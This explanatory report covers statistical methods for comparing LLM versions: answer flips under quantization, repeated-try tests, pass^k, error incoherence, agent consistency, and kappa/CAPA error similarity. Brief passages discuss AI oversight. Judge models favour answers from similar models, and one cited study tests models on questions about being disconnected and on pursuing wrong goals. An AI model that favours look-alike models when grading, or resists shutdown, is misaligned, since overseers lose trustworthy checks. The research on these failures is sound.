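Reruns also give a baseline for flips by showing how many an unchanged model produces. Rane found that an 8-bit key-value cache flipped 3.36% of results, while reordering the same requests flipped 1.72%. Compared with one reference run, the cache changed 63 answers from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong, so McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.93. Rane then repeated the experiment with slightly slower software that does its arithmetic in the same order whatever else the server is processing. Reruns and reordered runs now matched word for word, so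 the noise floor was zero. The 8-bit cache still flipped 3.91% of results, which rounding differences between runs can't explain.

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, found a similar gap in two Cloudflare models that choose one option from a fixed list. On 2,400 questions, restarting the larger model or changing its serving software, batch size or low-level code never changed more than 22 of its choices. Storing it in a common 4-bit format changed 84. On the full set of 31,275 questions, the 4-bit copy got only six fewer right than the original, but it missed 436 that the original had got right and correctly answered 430 that the original had missed.

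These experiments show that compression changed more answers than restarting did, but not how likely the model now is to get each of those questions right. At temperature zero, a tiny shift can turn a near tie into a different answer every time, even though the probability of a correct answer at the settings people normally use might have moved only from 0.51 to 0.49. Measuring that probability requires asking each question many times at those settings.

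### Ten tries per question

Repeated answers to the same question are not independent evidence about the model's accuracy. Suppose a test gives 85 losses and 75 gains, for a p-value of 0.24. If someone ran both versions ten times at temperature zero and got identical answers each time, pooling the runs would give 850 losses and 750 gains and lower the p-value to 0.007, although the extra runs added no information. Kübler and colleagues therefore average the tries for each question before comparing the versions.

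*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar error by running 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. Treating each model's 495 runs as 495 separate problems made the margin of error for performance on new problems about half as wide as it should have been.

Cacioli used repeated tries to look for changes in single questions. Besides Llama 3, the study put the same 2,000 questions, which came from MMLU-Pro, ten times each to Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. All four models have 7 to 8 billion parameters and ran at a temperature of 0.7. To decide which questions had changed between versions, Cacioli borrowed the reliable change index from clinical psychology, where researchers use it to judge whether a patient's score has moved by more than measurement error:

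reliable change index = (new pass rate − old pass rate) / standard error of the difference.

Cacioli estimated the standard error by splitting each question's ten tries into random halves and checking how closely the halves agreed. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable gain and one below −1.96 as a reliable loss. For both pairs of models, a question therefore counted as changed if its number of right answers rose or fell by at least two out of ten.

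By this measure, performance reliably improved on 11.0% of questions between the Llama versions, reliably worsened on 10.3%, and showed no reliable change on 78.7%. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Between the Qwen versions, performance reliably improved on 15.3% of questions, reliably worsened on 12.7%, and showed no reliable change on 72.0%. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points. Llama 3.1 worsened on more physics questions than it improved on, and Qwen3 did the same in law.

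The Llama figures are inconsistent, however. The full results imply that 426 of the 2,000 questions changed, but a separate analysis found 591 changes among the 952 questions that were not stuck at zero or ten for both versions. If 591 is right, only about 70% of the 2,000 questions were unchanged.

Cacioli's index also uses one standard error for every question in a pair. The many questions that a model always or never gets right keep that standard error small, but results vary much more on questions it gets right only some of the time. If a model's pass probability on a question is 0.5 and doesn't change, two sets of ten tries will still differ by two or more correct answers about half the time. Many of the smaller "reliable" changes could therefore be chance. The larger ones are more convincing. Among the questions that counted as changed, the median change was five answers out of ten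 for Llama and nine out of ten for Qwen, and chance would almost never produce a change of nine.

Cacioli checked the results against a permutation null, which shows how the data would look if the version labels meant nothing. To build it, a computer repeatedly reassigns the labels at random and reruns the analysis. Here it appears to have swapped each question's ten tries as a block. That would explain Qwen's upper limit of 299, which is the limit expected by chance if each of its 560 changed questions were equally likely to be a gain or a loss. But swapping whole blocks can only reverse a change, not alter its size, so this check can show whether gains outnumber losses but not whether single questions really changed. Qwen's 254 losses fell below the limit, and Cacioli concludes that relabelling could have produced them. If the tries were swapped as blocks, that result tells us little about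 whether the losses were real.

Cacioli also compared the ten-try results for Llama with a single answer per question at temperature zero. The single answers flipped on 329 questions, but 83 of those (25%) showed no reliable change over ten tries. Of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, 179 (42%) did not flip. The 25% is a share of the flips, although the paper describes it as a share of unchanged questions. Only about 5% of the questions with no reliable change flipped.

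### Fifty tries per question on three GPT upgrades

Xu and Wu used a stricter method on much larger commercial models. They compared each pair of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, asking each model 900 questions 50 times and collecting 135,000 responses. The questions were 500 from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, 100 from the hard part of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, and all 300 prompts from IFBench.

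A question counted as reliably better or worse only if it passed two tests. The first was Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability (the p-value) of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the right answers had been split between the two versions at random. A drop from 50 right answers out of 50 to 40 has a p-value of about 0.001, while a drop from 35 to 25 has a p-value of about 0.07, because scores in the middle of the range vary more by chance.

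Running this test on 300 questions with a cut-off of 0.05 could give around 15 false alarms even if nothing had changed. Xu and Wu therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which tightens the cut-off so that on average no more than about 5% of the questions it flags are false alarms. They also required a question's pass rate to change by at least 20 percentage points.

Their permutation null differs from Cacioli's in an important way. For each question they pooled the 100 individual answers from two versions, dealt them out at random into two groups of 50, and ran the whole procedure again. This breaks up any real difference between the versions. They did it 1,000 times for every comparison, and in at least 95% of the shuffles not a single question qualified as changed. With the real labels, 12 to 24% did:

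| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
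| | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

In the six comparisons where accuracy rose, the newer version did reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions. A company that approved upgrades on the average score alone would have accepted all six. The minimum effect of 20 points made little difference to these results, because with 50 tries the Fisher test rarely flags smaller changes. Lowering the minimum to 10 points would have raised the 8.3% to only 9.0%.

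Xu and Wu then looked at what a single run would have shown. They picked one of the 50 answers at random for each question and model and counted the flips. The table covers all nine comparisons, so each question appears three times:

| Verdict from 50 tries | Negative flip | Positive flip | No flip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably worse | 87 | 10 | 105 | 202 |
| Reliably better | 8 | 120 | 127 | 255 |
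| Practically equivalent | 26 | 25 | 1,817 | 1,868 |
| Inconclusive | 54 | 66 | 255 | 375 |
| Total | 175 | 221 | 2,304 | 2,700 |

Of the 202 reliable losses, only 87 (43%) appeared as negative flips, and ten appeared as gains. About half of the 175 negative flips were reliable losses. The two totals were fairly close, but the questions were often different. A single run may therefore give a fair idea of how much has changed but be a poor guide to which requests a business needs to fix.

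A reliable loss can still depend on how strict the scoring is. On IFBench, the three models scored 62.8%, 64.6% and 60.7% under strict scoring, but all scored between 69% and 70% under a looser rule that ignores surface formatting. The drop in the latest upgrade was 3.9 points under strict scoring but only 0.04 under the looser rule. Xu and Wu classified individual prompts only by their strict scores, so some of the 13.3% that reliably got worse in the latest upgrade probably failed only on formatting.

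The shares in the table would probably be lower on an ordinary set of questions, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks with many questions that models got right only some of the time. They screened 11 candidates using 30 questions from each. To qualify, a benchmark needed at least 35% of those questions to be ones that at least one model got right between 10% and 90% of the time. Popular tests such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond fell short, with 7% and 27%. Questions that every version always gets right leave little room for change. On the other hand, the 20-point minimum lowers the shares by leaving out smaller losses.

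The study covers one company's models and three benchmarks. It also lacks a control in which the same model answers all the questions again later. Xu and Wu tested the three models one after another between 30 July and 13 August 2026. If OpenAI had changed something on its servers during those two weeks, the effect would have counted as a difference between versions under the permutation null.

### How many tries and how many questions

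Evaluators with a fixed budget have to choose between asking more questions and asking each one more times, and the findings on which is better seem to conflict. Zhou and colleagues found that 79.7% of their programming problems had the same result on all five runs. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margin of error by only 14% for the typical model. But Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that averaging repeated answers often helps a great deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging cut the smallest detectable difference between two models from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

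Zhou and colleagues measured one model's score, which depends heavily on whether the test happens to contain hard or easy problems. Wang compared two models on the same problems, which cancels out most of the effect of difficulty, so random variation in the answers makes up a larger share of the remaining variation. Comparing two versions of a model is closer to Wang's case. Temperature also matters, since Zhou and colleagues mostly used 0.3, and Wang found that random variation in the answers tends to dominate between 0.7 and 1.

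Repeated tries are a better way to get steadier scores than lowering the temperature. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that lowering the temperature changes the model's behaviour and can make the average less certain, because the model then always gets right or always gets wrong the questions it used to get right some of the time.

Miller also separates the part of the uncertainty that repeated tries can reduce from the part they can't. From this, the number of questions needed to detect a change in accuracy is roughly

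questions = 7.85 × (*D* + *N*/*K*) / *δ*².

Here *δ* is the change to detect and *K* is the number of tries per question on each version. *N* is the random variation in the answers, the average of *p*(1 − *p*) for the old version plus the same average for the new one. *D* is the variance across questions of the lasting change in pass probability. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

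With one try per question, *D* + *N* is about equal to the share of questions that flip. In the example that was 16%, or 0.16. Suppose half of it is random variation and half is lasting change, so that *N* and *D* are both 0.08. Detecting a change of 2 points would then take:

| Tries per question | Questions needed | Answers from each version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,140 | 3,140 |
| 4 | 1,960 | 7,850 |
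| 10 | 1,730 | 17,300 |
| Unlimited | 1,570 | Unlimited |

Adding new questions is better if they are easy to write and check, but repeated tries make sense when good questions are scarce. Under these assumptions, no number of tries would make a test of 1,000 questions large enough. If all the flips were random variation, though, ten tries on about 310 questions would be enough. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per question to find out how much of the variation is random.

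Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping questions that never flip when the old version answers them repeatedly. On MMLU-Pro, this removed nearly half the questions but kept 1,662 of the 1,864 flips caused by an 8-bit cache. This is sensible for detecting a change in the average, but it drops questions that the old version always got right, and users are most likely to notice when the new version gets one of those wrong.

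Finding out which questions changed takes many more tries. For a question that the model gets right about half the time, the success rates of two versions must differ by more than roughly 44 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance with 10 tries per version, 20 points with 50 tries, and 10 points with 200. Testing hundreds of questions at once requires an even larger difference on each. A business with 30 prompts that must keep working could run each one 200 times on both versions, which takes 12,000 requests. Doing the same for 3,000 benchmark questions would take 1.2 million.

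## Errors that recur and errors that vary between runs

Repeated runs also show whether a model fails the same questions every time. Take again two models that average 80% on 1,000 questions. The steady model always fails the same 200, while the erratic model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. If each model answered every question five times, the steady model would get all five answers right on 80% of the questions, and the erratic model would do so on about 33% (0.8⁵).

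If a vendor replaced the steady model with the erratic one, accuracy would stay at about 80%. Comparing one run of each model would show about 160 negative flips and 160 positive flips, but in a second run of the erratic model, most of the negative flips would be on different questions.

### Right every time, or right at least once

Researchers write the share of questions that a model gets right on all of *k* tries as pass^k. A measure with a confusingly similar name, pass@k, is the share it gets right on at least one of *k* tries. If *p* is a question's pass probability, then

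pass^k = average of *p*ᵏ over all questions

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ over all questions.

Both equal accuracy when *k* is 1. With more tries, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall, unless every error recurs:

| Tries | Steady model, both measures | Erratic model, pass@k | Erratic model, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 96% | 64% |
| 5 | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
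| 10 | 80% | Nearly 100% | 11% |

Pass@k suits a programmer who can test ten attempts and keep one that works, while pass^k suits a business that has to act on whatever answer comes back. The two measures can differ widely. In Cacioli's data, Llama 3 got 26% of the 2,000 questions right on all ten tries and 55% right at least once.

For a model with accuracy *a*, pass^k (the share of questions it answers correctly on all *k* tries) must lie between *a*ᵏ and *a*. For five tries at 80% accuracy, that range is 33% to 80%. The higher the result is within the range, the more of the model's errors recur from run to run. If a new version has the same accuracy as the old one but a clearly lower pass^k, some recurring errors have been replaced by errors that vary between runs.

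Estimating pass^k takes at least *k* tries per question. Raising the observed pass rate to the power *k* gives estimates that are too high on average. If a model gets a question right in five of six tries, this method estimates pass^4 as (5/6)^4, or 48%. A better method uses the fraction of all possible sets of four tries that contain no failures. Five of the 15 sets leave out the one failure, so the estimate is 33%.

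The measure applies to one question asked repeatedly. If a workflow consists of five different questions picked at random, either model has about a 33% chance of answering them all correctly. With the steady model, though, a given workflow will either succeed on every run or fail on every run until someone changes it.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Statisticians split a model's error into bias, which is how far its average prediction is from the truth, and variance, which is how much its predictions scatter around that average. They usually consider the scatter from training the model many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead kept each trained model fixed and gave it the same task many times.

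The split is easiest to see when each try scores 1 or 0. On a question with pass probability *p*, the average result is *p* and the target is 1, so

error = 1 − *p*

bias² = (1 − *p*)²

variance = *p*(1 − *p*).

A question's error is the sum of its bias² and its variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the variance summed over all questions, divided by the total error. The erratic model has an error of 0.20 on each question, with 0.04 from bias² and 0.16 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 80%. The steady model has no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0%. With this kind of scoring, the ratio is the chance that a failed attempt would have succeeded if rerun.

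On multiple-choice questions, the researchers also take into account which wrong option the model picked. A model that never picks the right option but picks each of three wrong ones equally often has an error-incoherence of one third under squared-error scoring, even though rerunning it would never produce a right answer. The paper's main results use a logarithmic score, and the researchers report the same overall pattern with squared error.

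### Reasoning length and model size

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, all of which are now well behind the leading models. The tests included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU, SWE-bench (fixing problems in real software as an agent, scored with unit tests), and a set of safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

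The models did each task at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, they made three attempts with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. The variance on those two tests therefore includes sensitivity to the examples as well as chance, and it would probably be somewhat lower for a user who always sends the same prompt.

The clearest result is that, on each of these tests, errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so difficulty could explain the trend. To check, the researchers split the tries on each question at the median length. The longer tries had similar accuracy to the shorter ones but substantially higher error-incoherence.

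Longer reasoning may accompany erratic answers without causing them, since a model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on MMLU questions of every difficulty. Their errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Larger Gemma 3 models also made more incoherent errors on the hardest questions, but larger Llama 3 models did not.

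Error-incoherence can rise even when a model's answers vary less. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.06, error-incoherence rises from 25% to about 38%. Something similar happened with Qwen3 on the hardest questions, where bias fell faster than variance. If two versions have equal accuracy and evaluators score each try only as right or wrong, the total error is the same for both, so higher error-incoherence does mean more variance.

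The experiments by Hägele and colleagues are weak evidence for their broader prediction that the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Bias on a science exam mostly reflects what a model doesn't know or consistently misunderstands, which is very different from having a goal of its own. A system could also pursue one wrong goal by many means, and it might then look incoherent on a measure of how its outputs vary.

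The researchers acknowledge part of this problem. They believe the training objectives for their tasks were not seriously wrong, and they worry that bias would dominate in settings with seriously wrong objectives. They also didn't test why incoherence rises with length. The measure is still useful for comparing versions, because that comparison doesn't depend on what the errors imply about goals.

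### Agents that succeed on some runs and fail on others

Errors that vary between runs are more troublesome when a model takes actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that approves a refund on three out of five attempts and refuses it on the other two, though the request and the policy are the same. Two customers in the same position would get different treatment, which could damage the airline's reputation and perhaps expose it to legal claims.

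The framework borrows from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It divides reliability into four dimensions, covered by twelve measures. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with rephrased instructions, tool failures and changes in data formats. Predictability is whether its confidence indicates when it will fail. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results. The overall score averages the first three dimensions and leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

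For consistency of outcomes, the formula is

outcome consistency = average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks,

where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The steady model from the example would score 1 and the erratic one 0.36. With only five runs per task, as in this study, the result is too high on average. An agent with even odds on every task would score about 0.2.

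Outcome consistency, error-incoherence and pass^k with two tries always rank two equally accurate versions the same way by how erratic they are, apart from sampling error. This is because, at equal accuracy, all three depend only on the average of *p*(1 − *p*).

Outcome consistency can be misleading when accuracy differs. If an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency score falls from 0.64 to 0, while an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models became more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they failed them every time.

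The study used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, which covers general assistant work such as looking things up on the web and working with files. The other benchmark was τ-bench, a customer service simulation that Yao and colleagues introduced together with pass^k in 2024. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

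Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to use the same kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order. Agents' confidence came closer to their actual success rates, and the newest models broke fewer rules.

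The formula may explain part of the lag in consistency, since a model loses points when it starts to succeed occasionally on tasks it used to fail. It can't explain everything, because the overall score also includes robustness and predictability. With only 26 airline tasks, chance can also affect comparisons between individual models. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, so agents at ordinary settings might be less consistent than they were in these tests.

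### Easy questions with sixteen answers each

A model that is right almost every time can still score much lower on a test of consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. In one, the model is shown a neon sign and must give the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

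In Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, a model gets credit for a family of four question variants only if it answers each one correctly on all four tries (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models got 96 to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when scored by family. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% of families. The weakest of the 18 models got credit for 18.6% of families.

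A large drop is expected because each family gives a model 16 chances to make a mistake. If Astra's errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few families. Its two scores imply that the families it failed had, on average, between four and five wrong answers out of 16. That is slightly more than the four it would get by always failing one of the four questions, although the errors could also be spread over several questions.

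The family score therefore combines two problems. A model may answer the same question differently between tries, or it may always fail one variant. Computing pass^k separately for each question would help tell them apart. For an automated process that handles many versions of the same request, the combined score may be more useful, since either problem would interrupt the process.

Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less on those questions than on text, which suggests that many of these errors come from misreading the image and that more reasoning can't easily correct them.

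The scores would probably be higher on a random selection of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five somewhat older models failed it at least once in four tries. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the original questions, so the best models may already be more accurate than a typical person on one try. There is no matching human figure for answering every question correctly 16 times.

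### Voting and working around errors

Taking the most common of several answers reduces errors that vary between runs. With five tries per question, a majority vote would raise the erratic model's accuracy from 80% to 94%, and with 11 tries to about 99%. The steady model would stay at 80% however many times it answered.

Hägele and colleagues tested a related method with o4-mini on GPQA, averaging the probabilities the model gave each option over groups of up to 32 tries. Variance, the part of the error that changes between runs, fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias, the part that recurs, stayed the same.

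Voting can also lower accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. A majority vote over five tries would be right only 32% of the time. If the wrong answers were scattered over many options, the right one would usually win with enough tries. Voting therefore works best when a model's mistakes on a question differ from one another.

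Repeating a task also costs more and isn't always possible. A company can compare five drafts of a letter, but it can't have an agent issue the same refund five times to find the most common amount. The agent could instead propose an action five times before carrying one out, but this helps only if the error is in the choice of action.

Adding agents has a similar limit. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. If three agents each fail in 20% of cases, all three fail together in 0.8% of cases when their failures are independent, but in 20% when they fail on the same cases, as the steady model does.

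Recurring errors are easier to work around than errors that vary between runs. A firm that knows its model always gets a certain kind of tax calculation wrong can send those cases to an accountant. Developers can also reproduce the error and check whether a fix worked. The workaround depends on the failures having something recognisable in common. If a model always failed the same fifth of questions and they had no visible pattern, the errors would be hard to avoid, except for a user who sends exactly the same requests repeatedly.

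How much the pattern matters also depends on whether anyone reviews the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. A person who reviews every draft can discard the bad ones they notice. An unattended process needs either a high pass^k or failures predictable enough that the tasks likely to fail can be diverted beforehand.

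An update can make such workarounds obsolete. If the new version also fails a fixed fifth of the questions, but a different fifth, the firm will keep sending its accountant the tax cases that the model can now handle, while new failures go unchecked. Users who vote over several tries have less to relearn, but they should check that the new version's errors still vary. If its errors recur, five runs would cost just as much, but voting would not improve on the accuracy of a single run, even if that accuracy is the same as before.

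## Whether two versions make the same mistakes

Researchers separately measure whether two versions fail the same cases and whether they give the same wrong answers. If a firm sends tax cases to an accountant because the old model always failed them, it needs to know whether the new version fails the same cases. Whether the wrong answers match may also matter. For example, two versions that both get the date of a treaty wrong can give the same wrong year or different ones.

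### Failing on the same questions

In the example with 1,000 questions, the two versions were both right on 720 and both wrong on 120, so they had the same result on 84% of the questions. But two versions with 80% accuracy would often match even if their errors had nothing to do with each other. They would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, which adds up to 68%. Error consistency measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the two versions covered:

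error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

= (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

The formula is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960 for comparing how two people sort the same things into categories. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied it to right and wrong answers to find out whether image classifiers recognise objects the way people do. They compared 16 standard classifiers with human volunteers on silhouettes, line drawings, and pictures of one object with the surface texture of another. The classifiers shared errors with one another more than people did. But on the line drawings and the texture pictures, kappa between classifiers and people was close to zero. Geirhos and colleagues argue that two systems with the same strategy must fail on the same images, but that systems with different strategies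 could do so too.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple way to interpret kappa for two equally accurate models. A kappa of 0.5 would result if the new version copied the old version's result on half of the questions and answered the other half independently, with 80% accuracy. At equal accuracy, kappa also equals 1 minus the relative negative flip rate, which was 50% here, so kappa restates the flip count on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same questions.

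Kappa is negative when two versions share fewer failures than expected by chance. At 80% accuracy, the lowest possible value is −0.25, which occurs when the versions share no failures and so agree on only 600 of 1,000 questions. The lowest value is −1 at 50% accuracy and about −0.05 at 95%.

Random variation also lowers kappa. Between two runs of the same model, kappa would be 1 for the steady model from the previous section and about 0 for the erratic one. An unchanged model can also produce 80 flips in each direction, so a kappa of 0.5 doesn't prove that the update changed anything. As with flips, the baseline is the value between two runs of the old version.

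### How accuracy limits kappa

Kappa corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, but accuracy still limits the values it can take. Suppose an old version scores 85% and a new one 95%, and the new one fails only on questions that the old one also failed. Kappa is then only 0.46, the highest value possible at those accuracies. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, show that if two accuracies differ by *d*, kappa can't exceed (1 − *d*)²/(1 + *d*²). For a gap of 10 points that limit is 0.80, and only models with accuracies of 45% and 55% could reach it. They argue that such gaps partly explain why classifiers and people seemed to have so little in common.

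When two versions have equal accuracy, this ceiling rises to 1, so kappa is easier to interpret for tied versions than for most other pairs. It is still noisy when errors are rare. On 1,000 questions at 80% accuracy, a kappa of 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.07, and each additional shared failure raises kappa by 0.006. At 98% accuracy, each version has only 20 failures, and one more shared failure raises kappa by 0.05. Klein and colleagues reanalysed published results on image classifiers and found that many reported differences between models could have been chance, although the gap between people and machines remained.

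Two models can also have a high kappa because they share a bias that has little to do with the questions, such as favouring a particular answer letter in multiple-choice tests. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain letters, which stayed with those letters when Ali rotated the options. It depended mostly on one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and only a smaller pattern remained without it. Presenting the options in several orders is an easy way to check for a letter preference.

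### Giving the same wrong answer

Kappa shows that the two versions share more failures than expected by chance, but not whether they gave the same wrong answers. To measure that, researchers take the 120 questions that both versions got wrong and calculate the share on which their answers match. Suppose they match on 72, or 60%. If each question has four options, two versions that picked at random among the three wrong ones would match about a third of the time, or on 40 questions. With ten options, they would match about one time in nine.

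Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both kinds of similarity in one number, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It uses the probability that a model gives to each option in a multiple-choice question:

1. For each option, multiply the two versions' probabilities, then add up the products. If one version gives the options 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%, and the other gives them 60%, 30%, 10% and 0%, the sum is 0.42 + 0.06 + 0.01, or 0.49. This is how often they would give the same answer if each drew an option at random according to its probabilities.
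2. Average this over all the questions to get the observed agreement.
3. Work out the expected agreement for two unrelated models. Multiply the average probabilities that the versions give to the right option. Then multiply the average probabilities that they give to wrong options and divide by the number of wrong options, on the assumption that unrelated models spread their errors evenly. Add the two results.
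4. Put the observed and expected agreement into the formula for kappa.

If the probabilities aren't available, the chosen option gets a probability of 1 and the others get 0. In the example, the versions gave the same answer on 720 + 72 questions, so the observed agreement is 0.792. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653, which makes CAPA 0.40. CAPA would be 0.54 if the versions had given the same wrong answer on all 120 questions they both failed, and 0.19 if they had done so on none. Kappa would be 0.5 in every case.

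Goel and colleagues included probabilities in CAPA because two nearly identical models can choose different answers, as when one gives the right one of two options a 51% probability and the other gives it 49%. Even with probabilities, though, the observed agreement of such a pair is only about 0.50. A model that is unsure of its answers gets a low CAPA even when compared with an exact copy of itself, so a low value can mean that two models are different or that they are uncertain.

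### When shared mistakes help and when they hurt

When a new version replaces an old one, people usually want it to repeat familiar mistakes, because users have already learned to work around them. But people using one model to check another want the two to make different mistakes. The table shows the effect on each use when two versions, each 80% accurate, answer the same 1,000 questions. It assumes they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong.

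| Kappa | New failures after the update | Failures both versions share | Shared failures with the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 40 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 120 | 72 |
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 120 |

Suppose a company runs both versions on every request and has a person review any request on which the answers differ. This comparison would miss 24 of the new version's 200 errors at a kappa of 0 and 120 at a kappa of 1. But a company that switches from the old version to the new one would see 160 new failures at a kappa of 0 and none at a kappa of 1.

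A company that adopts the new version and keeps the old one as a check can't minimize both new errors and errors the two versions share. Each of the new version's 200 errors is one or the other, so fewer of one kind means more of the other. An upgrade that customers barely notice because it adds few new errors may leave the old version with little value as a check.

The same problem arises when one model grades another's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the reference answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose CAPA with them was higher, even after controlling for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One Qwen model judged a much smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model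 51%. Shared mistakes can make a judge miss more errors, because it may accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

### More accurate models and more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison so far, found that models from different companies often gave the same wrong answers on two public leaderboards. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. On Stanford's HELM, with 71 models and four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

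Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed somewhat more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers took company and design into account. On Helm, their regression implies an agreement rate of about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation above average.

Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On both benchmarks, models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, especially among instruction-tuned models. Since the models in each group had similar accuracy, the ceiling on kappa-like measures can't explain much of this result. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers concluded that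 difficulty was not a major cause.

These studies used models that are now old. The best recent evidence on stronger ones comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which models picked the better of two responses. With only two options, models that are both wrong must have made the same mistake. The paper reports the correlation between the models' errors, which is nearly the same as kappa when accuracies are equal. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for such judgments, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five small open-weight models averaged 66%, with a correlation of 0.20.

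Adjusting for difficulty, as measured by the small models, barely changed the correlation between the leading models' errors. Those errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the small models' errors. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the three leading models' errors were again highly correlated (0.60), but the errors of three Gemini models (0.32) were barely more correlated than those of the small models (0.29).

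A checker that makes different errors must also be accurate enough to help. Adding the five small models to six leading ones made the group's errors more varied, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time on RewardBench, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

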